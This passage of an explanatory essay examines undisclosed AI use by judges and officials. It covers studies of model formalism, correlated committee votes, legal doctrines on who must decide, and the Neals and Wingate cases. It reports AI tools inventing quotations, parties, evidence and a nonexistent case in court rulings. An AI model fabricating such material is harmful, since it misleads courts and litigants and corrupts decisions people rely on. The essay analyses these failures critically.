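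The model did not necessarily judge better. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. The model's answers also closely resembled those of 91 law students who had taken the same test, and Posner and Saran point out that few people would prefer students to experienced judges. They think a judge's willingness to bend a rule that would produce a bad result may be a strength. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about this. Formalists want judges to apply the rules as written, while realists think judges do, and sometimes should, also weigh policy and morality.

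The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), makes the judges harder to defend. It used a routine car accident in which the only question was which of two states' laws applied. One state capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the other allowed the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The 61 federal judges who had taken the test earlier chose it 52% of the time, close to chance, and sympathy for either party did not explain their choices. Posner and Saran note that some judges had to apply a flexible standard, which may have given them discretion to depart from the expected answer, but others had a plain rule that the law of the place of the accident applied.

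Whichever side is right, a judge who adopts a model's answers without disclosing it also takes on its method. If the 31 judges had each let GPT-4o decide the sympathetic commander's appeal, most would have upheld his conviction instead of reversing it. Every opinion would have stated the law correctly, so a higher court would have found nothing to correct. Yet the judge whom the law appointed to hear the commander would not have decided his appeal. If many judges did the same, a court system could become more formalist without any legislature or senior court having chosen that.

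A better prompt may not correct the model's formalism. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the sympathetic commander's case as a legal realist would. It still upheld the conviction every time, but gave policy reasons. A judge who tested a formalist conclusion this way would get the same conclusion in different language, and might mistake it for a second opinion.

Models also respond strongly to how well each side argues. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis had four models of varying quality write the arguments in real appeals that had divided the judges. They then had 20 other models or model set-ups decide the appeals, in 24,000 runs (Suttle 2026, *Judge Dread?*). When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the model that decided. Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, the merits of the cases cannot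 explain this. Nobody has run the same test on human judges, who may be just as easy to persuade. But if a court doesn't disclose that a model will process their briefs, lawyers can't write with the model in mind.

### When colleagues follow the same model

Suppose a committee of nine votes on a question that has a right answer. Each member is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 90% of the time, because five or more members are rarely wrong together.

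Now suppose that half the time all nine members follow one model, which is also right 70% of the time. When they do, their majority vote is no more accurate than a single vote. The committee's overall accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70%, or about 80%. It makes twice as many wrong decisions as before, even though no member has become less accurate.

A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that a group effectively has:

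effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of members and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. In this example *r* is 0.5, because members move together half the time and independently the other half. Nine members are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8 independent opinions. Adding members barely helps, since even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two independent opinions. The formula strictly applies to averages, such as the mean of nine inflation forecasts. Correlation affects majority votes somewhat less here, and 80% is slightly more than three independent members would achieve.

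A more accurate model would improve the committee's decisions only if it were right more than 90% of the time, which is the accuracy the members could achieve together without it. But each member gains from following a model that is right more than 70% of the time. Every member could therefore sensibly decide to consult a model that is right 80% of the time, and the committee's decisions would become less accurate.

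Concealing the use of a model adds a further problem, because colleagues treat agreement as confirmation. Suppose two answers seem equally likely beforehand and all nine members vote for the same one. If the members are independent, the odds that they are right are about 2,000 to 1. If they all follow the model in half of cases, a unanimous vote usually means that they followed it, and the chance that they are right is only about 71%. Someone who knew about the model would have more confidence in a six-to-three vote, which could only have come from independent members and is right about 93% of the time. Someone who did not know would probably accept the unanimous vote without asking further questions.

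The example is deliberately extreme, since real members rarely all follow the same source. They already share some sources, such as the staff briefing, but everyone on the committee knows about the briefing and can allow for it.

It is not known how much using models would correlate the opinions of a real committee's members. Separate conversations with one model are not independent opinions, and Posner and Saran treat their 100 runs of GPT-4o as evidence about a single decision-maker. Using different companies' models may not make the opinions much more independent, at least on clear legal questions, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro also chose the correct state's law every time in the car accident case. On close questions the correlation could be much lower. *Silicon Formalism* cites work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models contradicted themselves on up to half of a set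 of hard legal disputes.

### Whether models could correct human bias

The case for using models starts from the errors people make without them. Besides anchoring, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges showed hindsight bias, confirmation bias and bias against members of other groups. They also describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions. Judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, but they released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with 48%. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

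Field trials of judges using algorithms have not produced results like this. In the first randomised field trial, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70% of the time and made about as many mistakes as judges without it. Nielsen's team reports that a second trial, in Iowa, changed bail decisions in both directions without a matching change in reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override such tools and show no sign of relying on them too much. This is the best evidence against automation bias in courts. But everyone knows the judge has seen the risk score, and overriding a number takes less work than rewriting ten pages of fluent AI-drafted reasons.

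The Pakistani experiment is the strongest evidence of a benefit from language models. A district with a typical share of judges who had both JudgeGPT and training in its use resolved about 1,850 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. The rate of appeals fell slightly, but appeals take years in Pakistan, so the researchers cannot yet tell whether higher courts reverse these decisions more or less often. The appeal rate is weak evidence of quality if the losing side does not know how the judge used the model.

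Public approval would be weak evidence that a human had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation carefully. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm acting alone less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared if a human reviewed its recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. People satisfied by a token review will not put much pressure on courts to do more.

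To show a net gain convincingly, researchers would start with decisions that someone can later check, such as bail rulings or inflation forecasts, and count the mistakes the model introduced as well as those it corrected. They would probably need to assign the tool to some judges and not others, as the Pakistani experiment did, and follow them for years. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how judges may respond more strongly to recommendations as they see more of them. If they do, a trial that supplies advice in only a few cases would underestimate its influence. For panels and committees, researchers would also have to measure how often members err on the same decision, which these trials cannot show because the doctors in them worked alone.

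Even if using a model makes decisions more accurate, the people involved might contribute little to the improvement. *AI Consilium* describes three randomised trials in which doctors working with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone. If the same held for judges, a court's decisions could become more accurate while its judges contributed less to the decisions they signed.

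## When a decision is still the decision-maker's own

The law has long objected to judges and officials signing decisions that somebody else made, even when the decisions are good. If a statute or contract gives a power to a particular person, that person must exercise it themselves. Nobody expects them to work without help, so it is difficult to tell when they have stopped making the decision.

### Help, delegation and abdication

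A decision-maker who gets help still weighs the material others have prepared. Delegation transfers the power to someone else, who then makes the decision and takes responsibility for it. In an abdication, the named person keeps the power and signs the decision, but someone else has made it. In the nurse's case, a staff summary is help. If the regulator's rules let one panel member decide minor complaints alone, that is delegation. A panel that signs whatever suspension the staff propose has abdicated.

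A language model can certainly help, but it can't take responsibility, so it is a poor candidate for delegation unless a legislature has provided for it. Australia has done so in places. Its Business Names Registration Act 2011 lets a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own. Without a law like that, a body that lets a model decide has probably abdicated, however good the model is. (Company directors have some legal protection when they rely on advisers, but they still have to make the decision.)

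### The one who decides must hear

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees for selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The market agencies that charged those fees sued, alleging that he had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not read their written arguments, and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument but had not made the decision.

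In 1936 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government had to answer the allegation that one man had heard the case and the Secretary had decided it, because an order made that way would have involved no real hearing. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. He distinguished this from delegation, in which the official who heard the argument would also have made the order, and the only question would have been whether the Secretary could give him that job.

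Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered and appraised the evidence that justified his order. By that standard, the nurse's panel could probably use a model's four-page summary if the members weighed its contents and checked the important points against the file. A court might still ask whether an unchecked model is a competent subordinate. A panel that adopted a six-month suspension from the model's output because it sounded about right would fail Hughes's test.

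By the time the case returned in 1938, the Secretary had testified that he had only sampled the evidence. He had also adopted findings drafted by the government's own staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court held the order void because the agencies had not had a full hearing. The Court objected mainly that they had never had a chance to answer the claims in those findings. A nurse whose panel privately reads a model's analysis could raise a similar objection. It would be somewhat weaker, because the staff who drafted the Secretary's findings had argued the government's side, while a model normally represents neither party. It would be much stronger if the model's analysis included a fact that nobody had mentioned at the hearing.

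The litigation reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), with over half a million dollars in disputed fees held by the lower court. The lower court had let the agencies question the Secretary about how he reached his conclusions, including how much of the record he had studied and how he had consulted his staff. The Supreme Court ruled that this questioning was improper because courts should respect the independence of administrators. The dispute thus established that officials must consider the evidence personally, but that the people affected can rarely ask whether they did, including by asking whether they put the file into ChatGPT.

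The exception, which dates from a 1971 case called *Overton Park*, is that a US court may inquire into an official's reasoning after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The Federalist Society quotes this test in its summary of a 2019 dispute over the national census. The challengers in that dispute met the test, and Gavoor and Platt (2020) recount that the Supreme Court went on to find that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question was a pretext. But the overwhelming majority of courts have declined to use the exception, according to the National Law Review's *Going Beyond*.

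An official who used an approved model without disclosing it has not obviously acted in bad faith, but an official who broke the agency's ban on chatbots, or falsely denied using one, is much closer to it. Either way, the challenger needs good evidence of what happened before the court will let them seek more.

### Officials who act in a minister's name

British law deals with the same problem by treating some decisions by officials as the minister's own. The rule comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 case about the wartime requisition of a factory. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* describes it as an implied power to authorise an official to act on the minister's behalf, whether or not the statute allows delegation. The judges reasoned that no minister could personally make every decision a department issues,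 and that the minister was responsible to Parliament for what officials did.

The *Carltona* principle, which treats an official's decision as the minister's, is hard to extend to software, even if a department's model is considered as much a part of the department as its staff. If an official uses a model for help and then decides, the principle applies as usual. If the official merely forwards the model's output, no official has exercised any judgement that the law could attribute to the minister. The minister can still answer to Parliament for having bought the system, but that is different from answering for a decision.

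Some powers are too serious for a minister to leave to others under *Carltona*. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial. *Held to account* (Parpworth, 2020) sets out the later question of whether the secretary of state had to consider the order personally. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that he did, and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. Since a junior minister's judgement could not replace the secretary of state's in that decision, an AI model's certainly could not.

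Which powers are in this category is not always clear. In an essay published by the Bar Council, Illingworth argued that the *Adams* ruling had left the doctrine "dangerously uncertain" and that government use of AI could make it irrelevant. The prediction about AI seems premature while officials still sign the letters, but this depends on how carefully they read them.

### A tax letter that was not a decision

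An Australian court has decided a case in which a tax officer didn't read a letter before it went out. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. The officer entered some details into a template, and the software produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. The officer had meant only to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office cancelled only a small part of the interest.

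In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court judges agreed that the tax office's letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally needs both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to bind the tax office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority took this test from an earlier migration case about when a tribunal's decision became final. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had made up his mind.

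Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an official who has authority to decide and sends a letter in the normal course of the job has made a decision, even if the letter is not what the official intended. He compared it to dictating a letter, getting back the wrong text and signing it without checking. He also warned that the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. *Deliberation and automation* likewise argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of what counts as a decision. But in October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's ruling stands.

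The majority's test favours the agency in practice, though it looks like a strict rule against leaving decisions to a model. Under the test, if a licensing officer sends out a model's refusal letter unread, nobody has reached a conclusion, and the applicant could argue that the application is still pending. But the majority expected such cases to be rare and said that anyone claiming that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion would usually need evidence. The tax office had that evidence because it could call its own officer to explain what he had been thinking. An applicant has no such witness and can't tell whether the officer read the letter before sending it.

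Kerr's approach would probably protect people better. A favourable letter would bind the agency unless a court set it aside, and the recipient of an unfavourable letter could at least challenge it as a decision. His prediction also looks better than the majority's, now that a model can write a different letter for every applicant.

### Judges who copied one side's arguments

Judges were adopting other people's text long before AI models could write it. Two appeals decided in May 2013 show how much of this practice courts will tolerate.

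In England, the trading company IG Markets sued a father and son over debts on their accounts. The judge found for the company in a judgment taken almost entirely from its barrister's closing submissions. He kept their structure and all the headings, and about 94% of the judgment was unaltered text, according to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for "plagiarism" of Counsel's closing submissions* (2013). The appeal judges called this "thoroughly bad practice" and agreed that it gave the impression that he had not considered both sides independently. They dismissed the appeal, with some hesitation, because they could see well enough why he had decided as he did. According to the New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), the ruling lets judges make extensive use of a party's submissions, with acknowledgement, but they must show that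 they have fully considered the opposing arguments.

*Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013) concerned a child who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge awarded about $4 million against three doctors, a nurse and a hospital. Of the 368 paragraphs in his judgment, 321 reproduced the family's written submissions without acknowledgement. An appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. Courts presume that a judge has done the job honestly unless the losing side has "cogent evidence" that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge did not put his or her mind to the case. This judge had rejected some of the family's key arguments, changed the amount of damages and written his final conclusions in his own words, so the evidence suggested that he had put his mind to it.

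The court then examined the substance and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants, several of them because nothing showed that the defendant's alleged negligence had caused the injury. The court treated these gaps as ordinary errors, which an appeal can correct without anyone asking how the judge worked, though one could also take them as a sign that the judge had not thought hard enough about the text he adopted.

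Some critics think courts are too lenient about copying. Chong (2022), in *Justice Shortchanged?*, objects to judgments that largely copy one litigant's prose, even when the judge acknowledges the source. Before the Canadian ruling, ABlawg (2012) pointed out that copying only from the winning side raised a question of bias that not all copying would raise.

If a model writes 94% of a judge's judgment, bias is less of a concern because the model did not work for either party. In most other respects, the judge's conduct is harder to defend, or at least harder to examine.

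The Canadian judgment survived because the judge had visibly departed from the text he was copying. A model can produce the same signs of independence by itself. It might draft a judgment that rejects three of the winner's arguments, reduces the damages and discusses the loser's case at length, even if the judge has not read a page of either side's submissions. Appeal judges who examined the reasons would then find plenty of apparent evidence that the judge had thought about the case.

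The losing parties in 2013 could also compare the judgment with the submissions and count the matching paragraphs. Parties can't do this with a model's draft, because it isn't in the court file. The other party has usually seen even one-sided submissions and had a chance to answer them, whereas nobody outside the judge's office has seen the draft.

A judge who told the model who should win and why, and then corrected its draft, would probably pass the 2013 test, but one who asked the model who should win and signed its answer would not. Because the two judgments could be identical, an appeal court would need to see the prompt, the draft and the judge's changes to apply the test properly.

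Acknowledging the model would not settle whether the decision was the judge's own either. The Canadian court observed that crediting copied text to its author "tells us nothing" about whether the judge thought about it. A note at the end of a judgment that AI helped draft it doesn't show this any better, and is useful mainly because it lets the parties know to ask.

### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

Legal observers cited in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* say *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first court case on whether AI-assisted drafting can invalidate an arbitrator's award. John LaPaglia, a consumer, had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. An arbitrator is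 a private decision-maker whose power comes from the parties' contract. This contract called for a neutral arbitrator and a written statement of reasons, and LaPaglia argued that this meant the arbitrator had to be human.

The challenger's evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was circumstantial. The arbitrator had issued an award of nearly 30 pages over the holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award because of Arbitrator's Alleged use of AI* lists allegations that he had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanting to finish before a trip. The award also contained uncited claims that neither side had made, including one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI.

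The stray facts are the strongest evidence here. They suggest that the arbitrator went outside the record, which would be a legitimate complaint whatever tool he used. But he could have found them with an ordinary web search or misremembered them. ChatGPT's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is very weak evidence. Valve replied that this opinion was LaPaglia's only purported evidence. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned his lawyer in the arbitration for submitting AI-fabricated citations, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports.

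One of LaPaglia's legal arguments relied on a 2016 case and deserved an answer. In that case, a federal appeals court set aside an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the arbitration panel and no one could tell whether he had influenced the other members. If judges treated a model the same way, a losing party would have to prove only that the arbitrator had used it, not that it had changed the result. Comparing the model to a clerk, rather than to an impostor with a vote, answers this argument only if the arbitrator made the decision himself, which was the point in dispute.

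On 9 December 2025 Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case without ruling on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether he was allowed to. She dismissed it because the dispute raised no question of federal law and did not involve the more than $75,000 that federal jurisdiction otherwise required. As of June 2026, Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) listed no later development.

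### Proving how someone decided

Unlike the parties in the older cases, LaPaglia had no inside evidence of how the decision was made. The market agencies obtained the Secretary's testimony before the Supreme Court ruled such questioning improper. The tax office had its officer's testimony and his note from the time, and the appellants in the copying cases had the original submissions. Each doctrine depends on what the decision-maker did or thought, and a decision-maker who uses a model privately and keeps no log may be the only person who knows what that was.

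Courts could shift some of this burden to the decision-maker. If a party gave specific reasons for suspicion, such as facts from outside the record, the decision-maker might have to state whether a model had supplied them. Canadian courts already lift a tribunal's deliberative secrecy on roughly that basis. But losing parties might routinely find something suspicious, and judges would then spend their time defending old decisions instead of making new ones. Requiring concrete signs would filter out many of these complaints, but it would also protect the most careful users of AI, whose text contains nothing odd. Under the present rules, someone who suspects undisclosed use mostly has to rely on the model having made a conspicuous mistake that nobody noticed before the decision came out.

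## Court cases in which undisclosed AI use came to light

Most US federal judges who answered a survey had used AI in their work at least once, but very few said they used it to write rulings. In December 2025, a team from Northwestern University, working with Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, emailed the survey to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 62% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed tools in judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most popular was the AI research feature of Westlaw, a legal database, which 38.4% had tried, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%.

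Judges mainly used AI to look things up. Of the 110 who answered a question about tasks, 30% had used it for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. Two judges (1.8%) had used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three had used it to edit them. Five said it informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

### How far to trust the survey

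Fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" just after saying that they used one or more of the listed tools, including three who used them weekly. Jaitley's team suggests that they forgot or that they use AI too rarely to count it. They may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, in which case they could wrongly tell a litigant, in good faith, that they don't use it.

The 62% figure could be far from the true share. Sampling error alone is about nine percentage points in either direction, and 390 of the 502 judges did not respond. The true share among all 502 could range from 14%, if none of those 390 had ever used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but it isn't clear whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, and judges who were uneasy about their own use may have ignored the email. The answers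 are also a year old, and only six came from appeals judges, so the survey provides almost no information about the courts that review other judges' work.

The figure for drafting is even less certain, because only two people answered yes. Scaled up to all 1,738 judges, it would mean that about 32 draft filed documents with AI, but the statistical range runs from about 4 to about 110.

The survey's questions covered tools, tasks, training and office policy, but not whether judges told the parties or anyone else that they had used AI. The survey is therefore evidence of how common AI use is, but not of how much of that use was undisclosed.

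### What judges know about their staff

Judges reported more AI use by their staff, including law clerks and interns, than by themselves. Nearly 40% said that their staff used it for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues think the real figure is probably higher, since judges may not know what their staff do. One judge, asked to describe staff use, wrote "I don't know." Another used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did, presumably without the knowledge of the parties in that judge's cases.

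A third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Where there is no policy, a clerk who uses a chatbot may not be breaking any rule, and no rule requires her to disclose it.

One judge's clerk wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI memo did not exist. The clerk told the judge, and there were no further consequences. That year, two other chambers issued rulings with text of much the same quality as the AI memo.

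### Judge Neals and the CorMedix opinion

Investors in CorMedix, which was seeking US approval for a treatment for catheter-related infections, sued its directors and officers, alleging that they had made misleading statements. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case.

On 22 July a lawyer for the defendants wrote to the judge that the opinion was full of mistakes. It contained made-up quotations from earlier decisions and said that judges had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. It also attributed two statements to the defendants that the investors had never accused them of making (Grassley, 2025). One quoted an executive as saying that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". These were the worst errors, because the lawsuit was about whether the defendants' statements were misleading.

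The lawyer's letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals did not mention it either. In a short order the next day, he wrote that the opinion had been "entered in error" and told the court's clerk to remove it from the docket, the public list of documents in a case. Reuters then reported, citing an unnamed person, that a "temporary assistant" had used an AI platform. On 19 August Neals issued a new opinion that again refused to dismiss the case. A footnote said that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. The footnote was accurate but incomplete, and someone who read only that would have assumed that an employee had uploaded the wrong file.

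The fuller explanation came from a Senate inquiry. On 6 October Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Neals eight questions, starting with whether anyone in the judge's chambers had used generative AI. He also asked why the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. The footnote did mention it, though Grassley could fairly have asked why the footnote was so brief.

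In a reply dated 20 October, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the opinion, "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. The draft went onto the docket before the usual checks. Neals had previously banned AI only verbally, so he put the ban in writing. It covers the use of generative AI for legal research and for drafting opinions or orders. Neals distinguished generative AI from ordinary research tools, in which some AI is now unavoidable, and noted that his chambers' citation checker contains AI.

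The intern hid the AI use from Judge Neals, who was then slow to tell the parties and did not say when he found out. If he knew by 19 August, he passed up an obvious opportunity to use the new opinion to explain the errors. If he did not, his conduct was not much better, because he had replaced a ruling containing fake quotations without establishing where they came from.

The second opinion reached the same result as the first, which is reasonable evidence that the errors made no difference. But the judge was reconsidering his own published conclusion, and people tend to stick to their first answer. It would have been a better test to have a different judge decide the matter without seeing the first opinion.

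### Judge Wingate and the Mississippi restraining order

In June 2025 teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order blocking the law until the court could consider it fully.

According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the lawsuit, including the Mississippi Library Association and a student union at Jackson State University, and two defendants who had not been sued. It asserted, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It also quoted the law as containing four phrases that are not in it, including "critical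 race theory", and cited sworn statements from four people who appeared nowhere in the record.

Lawyers for the state pointed out the errors on 22 July. Wingate's court removed the order from the docket and posted a corrected version with the original date of 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the first version, marked as superseded, but Wingate refused and called the inaccuracies "clerical". Reuters reported in early August that he would not explain the ruling.

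Grassley wrote to Wingate on the same day as he wrote to Neals. His letter cited reporting by Mississippi Today and, as News From The States pointed out, was a general oversight inquiry with no power to compel an answer. In a reply dated 21 October, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and that an early draft had then gone out without review. He said that by "clerical" he had meant that someone had failed to check certain facts, and that the legal reasoning and the result were sound.

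This explanation does not fit the errors very well. The 11 plaintiffs could not have come from public information on the docket, because they weren't listed there. A judge deciding whether to block a law is supposed to rely on evidence, which includes sworn statements. The wording of the law is also central to the legal reasoning.

Wingate also did not say whether the clerk had told him about Perplexity or whether using it broke any rule of his chambers, so the use might have been authorised, and Wingate might even have known about it. Neals was much clearer on both points.

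The two letters are otherwise oddly alike. Both contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", and the surrounding passages about levels of review match almost word for word. Perhaps the same person helped both judges, since both letters went to the director of the federal courts' administrative office, who passed them on to the Senate. There is nothing wrong with such help, but when two people are asked to account for themselves and give partly the same text, the forum that asked learns a little less than it seems to about what happened in each office.

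The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* contrasts Neals's written ban with Wingate's new routine, in which a second clerk reviews every draft and staff print and attach each cited case. Wingate's remedy seems better. Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite an existing ban, and a written ban, though harder to misunderstand than a spoken one, is just as easy to break in private. Printing the cases works even if nobody admits to using AI, because a clerk can't print a case that does not exist. It would not catch an invented witness, though, unless the second clerk also checked the draft against the evidence in the file.

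### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

In August 2025 Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law during the lawsuit. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. At the hearing one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not influenced Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

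Putting the question this way reversed the presumption that had protected the Canadian judge who copied one side's submissions. Wingate's supporters had to persuade the panel that the fabrications were harmless, which few litigants could do.

On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case to another judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion cited "extraordinarily grave errors" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The court describes reassignment as an extraordinary power and seldom uses it. It has two tests for reassignment, and the panel found that the case met both.

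The most damaging discovery was that the corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a decision of another federal appeals court. No such case exists. Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, three months before Wingate wrote to the Senate that his chambers had fixed the problem. His letter did not mention the false citation.

The surviving citation also undermines the main excuse in both letters, that a draft had skipped the normal review. The replacement came out after the state's lawyers had complained about fabrications, when one would expect someone to look up every case in it. Either nobody did, or the person who did failed to notice that one of the cases did not exist.

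Smith also harshly criticized the handling of the record. He described the replacement as unexplained and backdated, and wrote that the panel was "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion, because Wingate had removed it from public view. Wingate had defended the removal, saying that people might otherwise cite a flawed order and that a docket entry recorded the replacement. His concern was reasonable, particularly for litigants without lawyers, but a prominent "withdrawn" stamp on the first page would have addressed it and let the public see what he had withdrawn.

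The panel also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and might well have cancelled the injunction for that reason alone, so the ruling was not simply a penalty for using AI. The fabrications were in the restraining order, which the injunction had already replaced. Smith did link the AI use to the legal error, writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Robinson notes that one judge, Kurt Engelhardt, joined the opinion. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only its last paragraph, which contains the orders, so she agreed that the case needed a new judge but did not endorse what Smith said about Wingate.

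The court imposed no sanction on Wingate. The teachers and students lost most, although they had not written the faulty order or opposed the state's request to clarify it. They no longer have an injunction, even though the panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. In its opinion, the panel also told the next judge at some length how to interpret the law. According to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026), the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing passed or the court refused one.

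### A judge suspected without an error

Eight months earlier, in February 2026, the same appeals court ruled on a Texas election law case that had been decided by Xavier Rodriguez, the judge who helped to run the federal survey. In a footnote to the ruling, Judge Edith Jones questioned whether he had improperly used AI to reach his decision. She cited a newspaper article about an experiment of his, but her suspicion seems to have been unfounded.

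Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, argues that the footnote rests on a misreading of a newspaper article. He says Rodriguez finished his opinion before he ran the same evidence through an AI system to compare its output with his own analysis. Zeller is the general counsel of JetStream, a company that publishes advice on AI, and his piece is plainly a defence of Rodriguez, so readers may want a second source. But his account is specific, and they can check it against the newspaper article.

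Rodriguez came under suspicion because he had spoken publicly about his experiment. If he had told nobody, Jones would have had nothing to cite. Other judges who read the footnote may well conclude that it's safer not to talk about AI at all, as the experiments on trust would predict. A record of when he finished the opinion and when he ran the test would have helped Rodriguez more than any general assurance.

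### How the cases compare

| | CorMedix | Mississippi DEI law | Texas election law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the problem | The defendants' lawyer, 22 days after the ruling | The state's lawyers, 2 days after the ruling | An appeals judge, in a footnote |
| What prompted it | False quotations and case outcomes | Invented parties, evidence and quotations | A newspaper article |
| The judge's first explanation | Opinion "entered in error" | "Clerical" inaccuracies | The test came after the ruling, by Zeller's account |
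| Time from complaint to the judge's letter about AI | 90 days | 91 days | No comparable delay |
| What followed | A new opinion with the same result | A cancelled injunction and a new judge | Suspicion in a published opinion |

Judges Neals and Wingate each took about a day to take down a faulty ruling, but three months to give their own account of how AI had got into it. Difficulty in finding out can't explain the whole delay, because chambers are small offices and Reuters had the outline of the CorMedix story within a few weeks.

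No single forum fully explained either case. The opposing lawyers found the errors but got no explanation from the judges. Journalists identified AI as the probable cause. The Senate obtained the judges' own accounts but had no power to change either ruling. The Fifth Circuit could change the Mississippi ruling, and it relied on Wingate's letter to explain how the errors arose. Without the Senate's questions, the appeals judges would still have seen the fabrications but might have had to guess at their cause.

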